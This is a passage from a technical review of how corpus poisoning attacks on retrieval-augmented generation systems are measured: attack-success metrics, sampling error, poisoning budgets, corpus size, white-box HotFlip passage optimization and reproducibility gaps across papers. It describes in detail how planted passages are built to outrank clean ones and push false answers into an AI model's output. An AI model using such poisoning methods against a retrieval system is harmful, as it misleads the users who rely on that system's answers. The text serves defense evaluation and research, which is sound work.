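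ASR@k tests a retriever-side defense more directly than the end-to-end rate does, because it does not change when the owner replaces the language model. In the table above, replacing the model alone changed PoisonedRAG's success rate by up to 17 points. An owner who wants to know how many users would get a false answer still needs the end-to-end rate, measured with the model the system uses.

### Scores that combine relevance and poison

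Two of these papers define a joint score, which counts a query as good only if the retriever finds something relevant and returns no poison. Long and colleagues define safe retrieval accuracy as the share of queries whose ground-truth passage is in the top *k* while no planted passage is. Sung and colleagues define safe retrieval reliability for the top ten:

S(q) = 1 if T(q) ∩ R(q) ≠ ∅ and T(q) ∩ A = ∅, otherwise 0

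Here T(q) is the set of ten passages retrieved for query *q*, R(q) is the set of passages judged relevant to it, and A is the set of all planted passages, including those written for other queries. The score is the average of S(q). A clean corpus contains no planted passages, so the score on it equals Success@10.

A joint score measures the share of queries that retrieve a relevant passage and no poison, which cannot be worked out from two separate averages. If 70% of queries retrieve a relevant passage and 30% retrieve a planted one, that share could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. However, the joint score alone does not show whether a failed query retrieved no relevant passage, retrieved a planted one, or both.

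For example, on NQ queries with grammatical errors, Long and colleagues' backdoored retriever has a safe retrieval accuracy of 42.6% at *k* = 5 and 42.0% at *k* = 50, so it appears almost unchanged. They also report that, over the same range, ordinary retrieval accuracy rises from 47.9% to 72.5% and ASR@k from 18.9% to 46.0%. The full breakdown can be calculated from these figures by subtraction.

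| Share of queries with | Top 5 | Top 50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Relevant passage, no poison | 42.6% | 42.0% |
| Relevant passage and poison | 5.3% | 30.5% |
| Poison only | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| Neither | 38.5% | 11.9% |

When the retriever returns five results, most failures are queries for which it found nothing useful, and a better retriever might fix these. When it returns fifty, most failures are queries for which it found both the relevant passage and some poison, so the system needs a filter or a language model that can weigh conflicting passages. The failures also differ in how much harm they do, since a medical chatbot that finds only poison may give dangerous advice, while one that finds nothing can tell the user so.

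The joint score also doesn't reflect partial progress. In Sung and colleagues' test on SciFact with five planted passages per query, safe retrieval reliability was 0 for all three of their main retrievers because poison reached the top ten for every query. But the retrievers still found a relevant passage for 37% to 74% of queries. A defense that removed four of the five planted passages from each list would also have scored 0. Reporting Success@k and ASR@k with the joint score is enough to calculate all four rows of the breakdown, but showing partial removal requires a measure that counts planted passages, such as precision.

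### Sampling error

These rates are estimated from the queries researchers tested, and attack evaluations often use few queries. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defenses against poisoning in RAG. Eleven used 100 target queries per dataset, and two used 50.

If poison got through for a share *p* of *n* queries, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

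(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Queries tested | Interval if poison got through for 0% | Interval if it got through for 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0–16.1% | 2.8–30.1% |
| 50 | 0–7.1% | 4.3–21.4% |
| 100 | 0–3.7% | 5.5–17.4% |
| 1,000 | 0–0.4% | 8.3–12.0% |

A defense with a measured rate of 10% on 100 queries could have a true rate of 6% or 17%. Even if no poison is retrieved on 100 queries, the true rate could be more than 3%, which would matter a great deal for a service that answers a million questions a day.

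Results are sometimes based on fewer queries than they seem to be. Yin and colleagues sampled 100 queries per dataset but used only 20% of them, about 20, to measure retrieval. They average the results over several retrievers and settings, which smooths out differences between the settings, but every setting uses the same few queries.

The "±" in a table of results is sometimes a standard deviation rather than a margin of error. In the end-to-end results of *ProGRank*, an undefended system has an attack success rate of 0.940 ± 0.239 on HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions. Here 0.239 is the standard deviation of single outcomes, each of which is 0 or 1. With 100 questions, the standard error of the average is a tenth of that, about 0.024. Another attack in the same table has a success rate of 0.739 ± 0.449, and both numbers fit 17 successes out of 23 much better than any result out of 100.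 If the test did use 23 questions, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 54% to 87%.

These intervals cover only the choice of queries. A universal attack uses the same few passages for every query, so the result also depends on how effective those particular passages are. Zhong and colleagues attacked Contriever on NQ with ten passages and reached an ASR@20 of 98.1% when they started each passage from natural text, but 95.8% when they started from blank tokens. That 2.3-point difference is larger than the sampling interval, which is only about half a point either way with 3,452 test queries. An evaluation that builds its poison once cannot measure this kind of variation.

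Clean scores usually rest on more queries than attack scores, since researchers can use the whole test set. But the differences researchers have to detect are also smaller, often a point or two of nDCG. Queries vary widely in difficulty. Some have an nDCG@10 of 1 with or without the defense, and others have 0 either way. If researchers compute a separate confidence interval for each system's average, this variation makes both intervals wide. They can avoid this by subtracting the two scores for each query and computing one interval for the average difference.

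The gain comes from the correlation between the two systems' scores. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores across queries, the same for both systems, and ρ the correlation between them. The standard error of the average difference is then

σ √(2(1 − ρ) / n)

Treating the two runs as unrelated means setting ρ to 0. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that σ is 0.40, ρ is 0.95 and *n* is 300, as on SciFact. The 95% margin is ±0.064 if researchers ignore the pairing and ±0.014 if they use it, so a true drop of 0.03 would be clear only in the paired analysis.

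Sung and colleagues use the paired bootstrap, a version of this that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. A program samples queries from the test set with replacement until it has as many as the full set, averages their per-query differences, and repeats this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of these averages. They used it to compare planted passages with and without an added attacker's instruction. For BM25 on NFCorpus, the difference in nDCG@10 was 0.0039, with an interval from 0.0015 to 0.0069. The 323 queries were therefore enough to distinguish a difference of less than half a point from zero. A defense paper could do the same with its clean scores without extra evaluation, because the evaluation software already computes a score for every query.

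Per-query differences also show what kind of loss occurred. An average drop of 0.02 could mean that most queries lost a little, as might happen after retraining, or that 2% of queries fell from 1 to 0, as might happen when a filter removes their only relevant passage.

Comparing defenses query by query helps with poison rates as well. Suppose two defenses face the same 100 queries, and poison gets past the first on 10 of them and past the second on 4. If the second prevents six of the first's ten failures and adds none, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it prevents eight and adds two, that probability is about 11%. The published rates would be 10% and 4% in both cases, so readers can tell the cases apart only if the paper releases its results for each query.

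## Number of poisoned passages and size of the corpus

How often a retriever returns poisoned passages depends partly on how many the researchers planted, and papers report this amount in at least four ways. Some give the total number of poisoned passages, and some give the number per target query. Many give a percentage, which can refer to the clean corpus or to the corpus after the attack.

### Four ways to state the size of an attack

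Let *C* be the number of passages in the clean corpus, *t* the number of queries the attacker targets and *b* the number of passages he plants for each. Then

Total budget B = b × t

Ratio to the clean corpus = B / C

Poison share = B / (C + B)

A universal attack has a total budget but no budget per query, because the attacker writes every passage for all queries at once.

| Attack | Per query | Total | Ratio | Share |
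|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 universal passages in Natural Questions (NQ) | – | 500 | 0.019% | 0.019% |
| Five passages for each of 100 NQ questions | 5 | 500 | 0.019% | 0.019% |
| Five passages for one SciFact query | 5 | 5 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Five passages for each of SciFact's 300 queries | 5 | 1,500 | 28.9% | 22.45% |
| Five passages for each of NFCorpus's 323 queries | 5 | 1,615 | 44.5% | 30.77% |

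The attacks in the first two rows have the same total, ratio and share, but they target questions very differently. In the first, the attacker spreads 500 passages over everything a user might ask. In the second, the attacker writes five passages for each of 100 questions, enough to fill a top-five list, and none for the other 3,352 test questions.

The ratio of poisoned to clean passages is nearly equal to the poisoned share of the whole corpus when poison is rare, but the two differ more as poison becomes common. A corpus with "30% poison" has 30 poisoned passages for every 100 clean ones if the figure is a ratio, and 30 for every 70 if it is a share. A paper can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the number of poisoned passages and the number of clean ones.

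The total budget best reflects the attacker's effort, since the attacker has to write and place every passage. The poisoned share of the corpus matters to someone looking for the poison. With 500 planted passages in NQ, an auditor who inspects passages at random needs to read about 16,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A filter that wrongly removes 1% of clean passages would delete about 26,800 of them to catch at most 500 poisoned ones. Papers also use the share to measure how strong an attack is, but it is a poor measure of strength.

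### The ratio as a predictor of success

Zhong and colleagues built 50 universal passages to attack the retriever Contriever, using training questions from either NQ or MS MARCO. They inserted the same 50 into other corpora, so the proportion of poisoned passages varies only with the size of the corpus.

| Corpus | Clean passages | Ratio | ASR@20, built on NQ | ASR@20, built on MS MARCO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
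| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 0.0006% | 95.3% | – |
| FEVER | 5,416,568 | 0.0009% | 97.9% | 86.4% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 0.0010% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 0.0019% | – | 98.7% |
| Quora | 522,391 | 0.0096% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| TREC-COVID | 171,332 | 0.029% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 0.087% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| SCIDOCS | 25,657 | 0.19% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 0.58% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

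In these results, a higher ratio of poisoned passages to corpus size does not make a corpus easier to poison. ArguAna's ratio is about 600 times HotpotQA's, but the attack succeeds on 70% of ArguAna's queries and all of HotpotQA's. Across the eight corpora in each column, the rank correlation between ratio and success is −0.81 for the NQ passages and −0.54 for the MS MARCO passages.

The table doesn't show that small corpora are safer, because it mixes corpus size with domain shift, meaning how far a corpus's queries are from the questions the attacker trained on. HotpotQA, like NQ, consists of questions about facts in Wikipedia. The two smallest corpora, SCIDOCS and ArguAna, are among those furthest from the training questions. The task in SCIDOCS is to find the papers that a scientific paper cites, and the task in ArguAna is to find counterarguments.

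For each test query, Zhong and colleagues also found the most similar NQ training question and inserted only the passage, out of the 50, that best matched that question. On HotpotQA, this single passage still reached the top 20 for 97.3% of queries. The rate fell from 76.1% to 25.2% on SCIDOCS and from 69.6% to 23.5% on ArguAna. Similarity to a training question is therefore a poor predictor of which passage will work on those two corpora, and much of the attack's success there comes from having 50 different passages in the index.

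Building new passages for each corpus removes most of this confounder. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for four corpora in *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*, using the retriever GTR-base. They compared their genetic algorithm, DIGA, with HotFlip, the word-replacement technique behind Zhong and colleagues' attack. All figures are ASR@20.

| Corpus | Ratio of 50 passages | HotFlip, 1 passage | HotFlip, 50 passages | DIGA, 1 passage | DIGA, 50 passages |
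|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NQ | 0.0019% | 1.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| FiQA | 0.087% | 1.9% | 25.2% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| SciDocs | 0.19% | 1.8% | 14.3% | 0.9% | 20.3% |
| NFCorpus | 1.4% | 58.8% | 71.2% | 10.8% | 44.3% |

In this table, success mostly rises with the ratio, the reverse of the earlier table. But the ratio alone does not determine the success rate. One HotFlip passage in NFCorpus, a ratio of 0.028%, succeeds more than twice as often as 50 passages in FiQA, where the ratio is three times as high. The SciDocs results also somewhat overstate the attack's success, because that collection has no training queries and Wang and colleagues built the passages on the same queries they tested. The four sets of queries still differ in kind, so this table, like the first, does not isolate the effect of corpus size.

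### The score a planted passage has to reach

A retriever ranks passages by score, regardless of what fraction of the corpus is poisoned. For a given query, at least one planted passage is in the top *k* exactly when the best planted passage outscores the *k*-th best clean passage. For at least *m* planted passages to be in the top *k*, the *m*-th best of them must outscore the (*k* − *m* + 1)-th best clean passage. Filling a whole top-five list requires five planted passages to outscore the best clean passage, which is much harder than getting one of them to rank fifth.

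The size of the clean corpus affects retrieval only by changing these clean scores. A simple model gives a sense of how much. Suppose that a query's scores against the clean passages are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

s₍ₖ₎ ≈ μ + σ Φ⁻¹(1 − k/C)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For the tenth-best passage this gives the following.

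| Corpus | Clean passages | Tenth-best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| NFCorpus | 3,633 | 2.8 |
| SciFact | 5,183 | 2.9 |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 3.6 |
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 4.5 |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 4.7 |

NQ has 517 times as many passages as SciFact, but the score needed to reach the top ten is only 1.6 standard deviations higher. Another tenfold increase from NQ's size would raise it by about half a standard deviation. A poisoned passage that scores 5 standard deviations above the mean would reach the top ten in all five corpora, while one that scores 3 would do so only in the two smallest.

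The ratio does matter in one case, when planted passages score no better than ordinary ones. The expected number of planted passages in the top *k* is then *k* times the poison share. In the backdoor study by Long and colleagues, the poison share was 0.048%, so about 2.4% of queries should have at least one planted passage in the top 50. This is close to the 2.1% they measured for a retriever without the backdoor. Attackers optimize their passages to rank more often than this. By the same arithmetic, 50 random passages in HotpotQA would reach the top 20 for about one query in 5,000, while Zhong and colleagues' 50 optimized passages reached it for every query.

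The normal model is only an illustration, and several of its assumptions are false. Clean scores are not independent, since corpora contain near-duplicates and clusters of passages on one subject. The relevant passages usually form a small high-scoring group, and for a query with 38 of them, the tenth-best score depends more on that group than on the rest of the corpus. The model also allows scores above 1, the maximum for cosine similarity. The mean and standard deviation change with the retriever, the query and the corpus, so a passage 2.9 standard deviations above the mean in one collection could have a higher raw score than a passage 4.5 above it in another. SciFact's passages are all scientific, so a scientific claim may have many close neighbors there even though the corpus is small.

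*Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) provides evidence that strong clean competitors keep poisoned passages out of the results. It describes attacks on a system that looks up protein records to guide its designs. The corpus has 712,248 records, many written to a common template. When requests followed the same template, they had very close genuine matches, and planted records reached the top 16 for 58% of requests in the targeted attack and 14% in the universal one. When the same requests were written in free text, the rates rose to 97% and 60%. According to the study, only the strength of the genuine matches explains the difference, and rewording a request does not change the proportion of poisoned records in the corpus.

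### When only the corpus grows

The cleanest way to measure the effect of corpus size is to keep the queries and the attack fixed and add clean passages. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) comes close to this. Its attack produces one fluent passage for each of NQ's 3,452 test questions, and the retriever is Contriever. The paper's percentages are ratios to the clean corpus. The last column below adds the tenth-best score from the normal model.

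| Clean passages | Ratio | Hit rate, top ten | End-to-end success | Tenth-best score (model) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% | 3.7 |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% | 57.5% | 4.0 |
| 500,000 | 0.69% | 83.6% | 56.2% | 4.1 |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% | 4.3 |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 79.3% | 49.1% | 4.6 |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 46.2% | 4.8 |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 4.9 |

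When the corpus grows 210-fold, the ratio falls by the same factor and the hit rate falls by 12 points. This slow decline would be expected if poisoned passages have to beat a score that rises slowly. End-to-end success falls faster, by 18 points, perhaps because a larger corpus also supplies better clean passages to appear beside the planted one in the prompt. Qian notes that attacks were also weaker in larger corpora in a 2025 benchmark with expanded datasets.

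The 0.069% in the ratio column represents 3,452 poisoned passages in a corpus of five million, one written for each question, with a hit rate of 79.3%. An attacker interested in a single question would plant only one passage, a ratio of 0.00002%, and could expect about the same chance of success.

Two features of the experiment make the trend harder to interpret. For the three largest corpora, Qian scored a sample of 1,500 questions instead of all 3,452, with a margin of error of 2 to 2.5 points, so part of the difference between the results at one million and five million passages may come from the change of questions. The corpora of 361,000 passages or more also share a core that includes relevant passages and "hard negatives" (passages that look relevant but are not). Many of the strongest competitors were therefore present from the start, so the passages added later probably mattered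 less than they would have in a randomly built corpus.

Sampled corpora raise a similar problem in *ToxicRAG* (2026), which tests an attack on versions of HotpotQA with 1,000 to 100,000 documents. Each version keeps the relevant documents for the 100 target questions and fills the rest with random ones. According to the paper, this measures sensitivity to corpus size under controlled conditions and does not show how well the attack would work on the full index. The full index is 52 times larger than the largest version, and a random sample leaves out most of the documents on the same subject as a question, which would compete with the poisoned passages.

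A change in corpus size can also confound a comparison of something else. In *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), each attack plants two documents that work together, and retrieval counts as successful only if both reach the top results. On Security Stack Exchange, a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security, both reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks (38%). At least one did in 36 (72%), which is the figure comparable to an ordinary ASR@5. When Thornton added BM25 keyword scores to the ranking, none of the 50 attacks got both documents into the top results. A stronger attack, designed to satisfy the keyword scores as well, succeeded in all 25 trials, but those trials used a sample of 2,000 documents, about 3% of the corpus. In the normal model, that reduction lowers the fifth-best score from 3.8 to 2.8 standard deviations. Thornton reports no run of the weaker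 attack on the small sample, so the results can't show how much of the rise from 0% to 100% came from the stronger attack and how much from the smaller corpus.

His other results give size a smaller role. In a pilot with nine attacks on each of two corpora, this time counting the top ten, both documents got through in four attacks on Security Stack Exchange and in all nine on a set of 96,561 Wikipedia articles. The larger corpus was the easier one to poison. The queries were about matters such as bypassing authentication, and an encyclopedia probably has few passages that could compete on such a subject, whereas a security forum has thousands. On a still larger collection, 156,777 documents from a network security vendor, passages built with the vendor's own embedding model ranked first or second in three attacks out of three. These are very small samples, and the pilot repeats just three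 scenarios, but they agree with the protein study that nearby clean passages matter more than the total. (Thornton calls the Wikipedia set FEVER, but BEIR's corpus of that name has 5.4 million passages.)

### What additional passages achieve

How much adding poisoned passages helps an attack depends mainly on how well a single passage works. Zhong and colleagues attacked several retrievers on NQ, building separate passages for each one, and measured ASR@20.

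| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on NQ | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 50 poisoned passages, the ratio is 0.0019% in every row, but success ranges from 19% to 99%. Increasing the number of passages from one to ten raises success by 14 percentage points against the original Contriever and 52 against the fine-tuned one. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded on at least half of the queries for every retriever. A team that tests a defense on DPR with ten passages could therefore report a very low poison rate even though the attack rarely succeeds there without the defense.

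An attacker also needs more passages when part of their text is fixed. When Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a conspiracy slogan and optimized only the rest, one passage reached the top 20 of Contriever's results for 11.7% of queries, compared with 84.2% without the slogan. With ten passages, the rates were 59.6% and 98.1%.

Some researchers let the budget grow with the corpus. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025), the attacker knows no queries. The attacker groups the corpus into clusters and, for each one, plants a nonsensical passage with nearly the same vector as the document nearest the center. The number of clusters, and so of planted passages, is a percentage of the corpus, which the paper presents as a matter of fairness between corpora of different sizes. At 0.01%, the attacker gets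 268 passages in NQ, 38 in Touché-2020 and about six in FiQA. Whether that is fair is debatable. A larger corpus may cover more subjects and so need more passages, but the attacker still has to make and plant each one, and an optimized passage does not become 45 times less effective in a corpus 45 times larger. Proportional budgets also take a long time to test on large corpora. One percent of NQ is 26,815 passages, and at the paper's rate of about two minutes each, making them one after another would take more than five weeks. The paper omits some budgets from its NQ results because of the computation involved.

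Success generally rises with the budget on all three corpora. On Touché-2020 it is already high at 0.01%, and Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) suspect this is because its queries have many relevant documents, 19 on average. Their definition of success makes this very likely. They count an attack as successful if a planted passage ranks above the lowest-ranked relevant document, which may be far down the list when there are 19. In a separate test on Touché-2020, their crudest baseline, which adds random noise to a document's vectors, succeeded 41% of the time by this definition, although none of its passages reached the top ten. On Quora, where queries have 1.6 relevant documents on average and the retriever ranks them well, the same baseline succeeded 0.3% of the time. The rank a planted passage has to reach therefore depends on the corpus, so the rates can't be compared with ASR@10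 or ASR@20 at any budget.

In targeted attacks, an attacker with a fixed number of poisoned passages must choose between targeting more queries and using more passages per query. Qian's results on the 361,000-passage corpus allow a rough calculation for a total of 1,000 poisoned passages, assuming the hit rates stay the same at this scale.

| Use of 1,000 passages | Queries targeted | Hit rate, top ten | Queries reached |
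|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three for each query | 333 | 94.3% | 314 |
| One for each query | 1,000 | 84.6% | 846 |
| One for every two related queries | 2,000 | 76.3% | 1,526 |
| One for every five related queries | 5,000 | 58.4% | 2,920 |

The last plan has the lowest hit rate but affects more than three times as many queries as the plan with one passage per query. It works only if the attacker's queries come in related groups. Evaluating a defense by hit rate alone would make this plan look like the weakest attack, even though it affects the most queries.

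Planting more passages for the same query helps the attacker more after retrieval than during it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a question-answering system that cites its references. With one planted passage per question, the system cited it in all 225 poisoned answers, so more passages could not raise the rate at which poison was retrieved. Planting five per question increased their share of the references from about 22% to 42%, and the attack succeeded more often. Clean references also increased, from about 3.5 to 7 per answer, so the planted passages did not replace the correct evidence. In a system that retrieves a fixed number of passages *k*, five planted passages would have pushed clean ones out.

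Attack success depends more steeply on budget in *TRIS* (2026), a defense paper. In its test of an undefended system with NQ questions and 50 retrieved passages, the attack's end-to-end success rate was 0% with one planted passage per question, 47% with two and 66% with five. Testing with only one passage would therefore have missed the vulnerability. With 6 to 20 passages the rate stayed between 48% and 56%, but these runs used 25 questions, too few to show whether success levels off, falls or continues to rise slowly. A result of 52% on 25 questions has a 95% interval from 33% to 70%.

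In a very small collection, a few poisoned passages can fill most of the retrieved places. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes a store of rules in which a single planted rule, 1.6% of the total, appeared for about 85% of prompts. When planted rules made up 7.7% of the store, prompts contained 2.65 of them on average, and adding more barely raised that number because few places were left. Both percentages fit a store of about 60 rules, with one and then five planted ones. In NQ, 7.7% would be more than 200,000 passages.

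### One query at a time or all at once

When an evaluation covers several hundred target queries, researchers can plant the poisoned passages for one query, test it, and remove them before moving on to the next. Or they can plant the passages for all queries at once and test every query on the same corpus. Even with the same budget of, say, five passages per query, the two procedures poison very different shares of a small corpus.

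Sung and colleagues tested both the isolated and simultaneous conditions, with five poisoned passages per query. On SciFact, poisoned passages make up 0.10% of the corpus in the isolated condition and 22.45% in the simultaneous one.

| | Clean | Isolated | Simultaneous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SciFact, BM25, nDCG@10 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 0.188 |
| SciFact, BM25, Success@10 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.550 |
| SciFact, hybrid, nDCG@10 | 0.465 | 0.183 | 0.138 |
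| SciFact, hybrid, Success@10 | 0.663 | 0.547 | 0.410 |
| NFCorpus, hybrid, nDCG@10 | 0.267 | 0.160 | 0.138 |
| NFCorpus, hybrid, Success@10 | 0.622 | 0.551 | 0.520 |

For BM25 on SciFact, the five passages written for a query (0.10% of the corpus) lower its nDCG@10 by 0.407 on average, and the other 1,495 lower it by a further 0.067. The pattern is reversed for Success@10, which falls by 6 points with the first five passages and by another 19 with the rest. Passages written for other queries take some of the remaining places in the top ten, raising the average number of planted passages there from 5.0 to 6.2.

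In the same experiment, the share of NFCorpus queries for which BM25 returns one of the query's own planted passages in the top ten rises from 87.6% in the isolated condition to 97.2% in the simultaneous one. This increase is hard to explain because Sung and colleagues kept BM25's word statistics fixed, so additional passages should only be able to lower a passage's rank. A difference in how the software orders passages with equal scores might account for it. Sung and colleagues ran the simultaneous condition only with BM25, an older vector method and the hybrid of the two. They tested BGE-small, their modern dense retriever, only in the isolated condition, so these figures do not show how much interference would affect a dense retriever.

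The isolated condition is like an attacker who targets one question. The simultaneous condition on SciFact is like an attacker who has written more than a fifth of the collection, so it is more a stress test than a likely event. The distinction matters less on a large corpus. Five passages for each of NQ's 3,452 test questions would total 17,260, or 0.64% of the corpus, and most of them would be about subjects far from any given query.

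Targeting every test query also leaves no untargeted queries for measuring side effects. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* leaves some questions unpoisoned. With five planted passages per targeted question, accuracy on the unpoisoned questions was 4 points lower than in the clean run (95% interval from 9.1 points lower to 0.7 points higher). Of 150 answers, 13 went from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, which is too few changes to tell a side effect from chance.

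For a dense retriever with exact search, one simultaneous run gives both sets of results. A passage's score for a query does not depend on the other passages in the index, so researchers can recover the isolated ranking by deleting the passages planted for other queries from each ranked list, if they saved a long enough list.

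## What the attacker is assumed to know and do

Papers differ on whether the attacker has the retriever's weights, knows what users will ask, controls every word of a passage, has plenty of computing time, or knows which defense is running. They also differ on whether each planted passage must be retrieved for one query or thousands. Most of these assumptions can shift the measured poison retrieval rate by tens of percentage points, even when attackers plant the same number of passages.

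### The retriever under attack

Zhong and colleagues study a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the retriever's weights. Their method, HotFlip, sorts training queries into clusters and builds one passage per cluster. Each passage starts as 50 tokens (words or word pieces) of ordinary text. At each of 5,000 steps, the program picks a random position, uses the model's gradients to shortlist 100 replacement tokens, and makes the swap that most increases the passage's average similarity to a batch of the cluster's queries.

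The table compares the ASR@20 results for 50 passages on NQ, given earlier, with those on MS MARCO. The endings -ms, -mul and -nq mean that a model was trained on MS MARCO, several datasets and NQ, respectively.

| Retriever | NQ | MS MARCO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contriever | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Contriever-ms | 80.9% | 34.9% |
| ANCE | 34.3% | 11.6% |
| DPR-mul | 28.3% | 16.3% |
| DPR-nq | 18.8% | 13.9% |

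Without a defense, Contriever returns poison for nearly every query, so a defense tested on it looks necessary. The same defense looks unnecessary when tested on DPR-nq using MS MARCO with ten passages, where the undefended rate is only 2.6%. Reporting only the relative reduction makes results even harder to compare because it hides the undefended rate. A defense that stopped 80% of successful attacks on Contriever would still let poison through for 19.9% of NQ queries, more than DPR-nq does with no defense.

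Vector length explains part of the gap. Both models score by inner product, so a vector's length affects its score. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) measured the vectors of poisoned passages built for the ArguAna corpus. Against Contriever, the poisoned vectors had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages, which makes them about five times as long. Against Dragon+, a newer retriever that resists the attack better, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65, a difference of only 8%.

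### One attack, several results

Li and colleagues (2026) and Zhong and colleagues use the name "Contriever" for different models. In the 2026 paper it refers to contriever-msmarco, which Zhong and colleagues call Contriever-ms. With ten HotFlip passages, Li and colleagues report an ASR@20 of 78.8% on NQ and 49.0% on MS MARCO for this model. Zhong and colleagues report 52.5% and 20.9%, so the later attack was more successful. Their higher figures of 98.1% and 92.2% are for the model they call Contriever, and so don't show that the 2026 paper failed to reproduce the attack.

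The 2025 reproduction study tested both models with Zhong and colleagues' code and with a faster version of it. In the table, "±" marks the standard deviation over five random seeds.

| Retriever | Source | NQ | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Contriever | Zhong and colleagues | 98.1% | 92.2% |
| Contriever | Original code, rerun in 2025 | 97.2% ± 0.5 | 92.1% ± 3.8 |
| Contriever | Faster code, 2025 | 96.9% ± 0.4 | 90.2% ± 4.5 |
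| Contriever-ms | Zhong and colleagues | 52.5% | 20.9% |
| Contriever-ms | Original code, rerun in 2025 | 84.0% ± 1.6 | 60.9% ± 4.0 |
| Contriever-ms | Faster code, 2025 | 82.5% ± 2.3 | 63.2% ± 8.1 |
| Contriever-ms | Li and colleagues (2026) | 78.8% ± 4.0 | 49.0% ± 8.1 |

The results for plain Contriever agree closely, but Zhong and colleagues' figures for Contriever-ms don't match the rerun. The gap of 31.5 points on NQ is about 20 standard deviations, too large for random seeds to explain, and the rerun used the same code, number of steps and clustering method. Li and colleagues (2025) suspect a typo and wrote to ask, but had received no reply when they published. A single typo seems unlikely to explain the mismatch, because all six of the original figures for this model (with 1, 10 and 50 passages on two datasets) are lower than in the rerun. Zhong and colleagues' separate test of passage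 length also repeats the 80.9% and gives similar values for other lengths. The low figures may come from real runs with some undocumented difference, such as another version of the model.

The faster code averages the queries in a batch and compares the passage with that average, which cuts the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes. Under the inner product, this changes nothing in the quantity being maximized:

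(**q**₁ · **p** + … + **q**ₙ · **p**) / n = **q̄** · **p**

where **q̄** is the average query vector. Even so, ten passages reached 22.2% of NQ queries on ANCE with the faster code and 14.3% with the original, a difference far larger than the variation between seeds. Some other detail of the code must therefore matter.

The test set behind the MS MARCO columns is also unclear. The reproduction study lists 6,980 test queries, but its single-run results are all multiples of 1/43 (97.7% is 42/43, 95.3% is 41/43 and 25.6% is 11/43). Su and colleagues average over four runs, and all 15 of their MS MARCO results are multiples of 1/172, or 1/(4 × 43). TREC DL 19, a smaller test set for the same corpus, has 43 queries, so both papers probably used it. Some of Zhong and colleagues' MS MARCO figures also fit 43 queries (those for Contriever-ms, ANCE and DPR-mul with 10 and 50 passages), but those for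 Contriever do not, so the rows of their table may be based on different test sets.

The 2026 study must have used many more than 43 queries, because some of its standard deviations are only 0.1 points, and with 43 queries a single one changes the rate by 2.3 points. With 43 queries, a rate of 60.9% has a 95% interval from 46% to 74%, which includes the 2026 study's 49.0%. The remaining disagreement on MS MARCO may therefore be mostly due to which queries each team tested.

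The discrepancy is even larger for ANCE on NQ. With one HotFlip passage, Zhong and colleagues report 1.0%, and the rerun of their code gives the same result, but Su and colleagues report 65.7%. Su and colleagues used shorter passages and fewer steps, which should have weakened the attack, but they searched a sample of 10,000 passages instead of 2.7 million. In the simple normal model of clean scores, the smaller sample lowers the score needed to reach the top 20 from 4.3 standard deviations above the mean to 2.9.

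### What the attacker knows about the queries

Zhong and colleagues' attacker has 132,803 training questions for NQ and 532,761 for MS MARCO, of the same kind as the test queries. Few outsiders could get such a sample of a real system's traffic. The reproduction study therefore tested an attack that uses no queries. It clusters the corpus's own passages and builds poison passages whose vectors are close to each cluster's average. With poison at 0.01% of the corpus, about one passage in ArguAna and six in FiQA, ASR@20 was above 80% for Contriever and Contriever-ms. The same attack had little effect on DPR or Dragon+. For the Contriever models, knowing the queries seems to matter little, presumably because a vector with a very large norm scores well against almost any query.

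An attacker may also know part of a query. Sung and colleagues grade this knowledge by the number of words the attacker knows, such as two or four, and take the query's length into account. The average query has 3.3 words in NFCorpus and 12.4 in SciFact, so two words are more than half of the first but only about a sixth of the second. Fixing the number of known words would therefore give the attacker much more information about NFCorpus queries than about SciFact queries.

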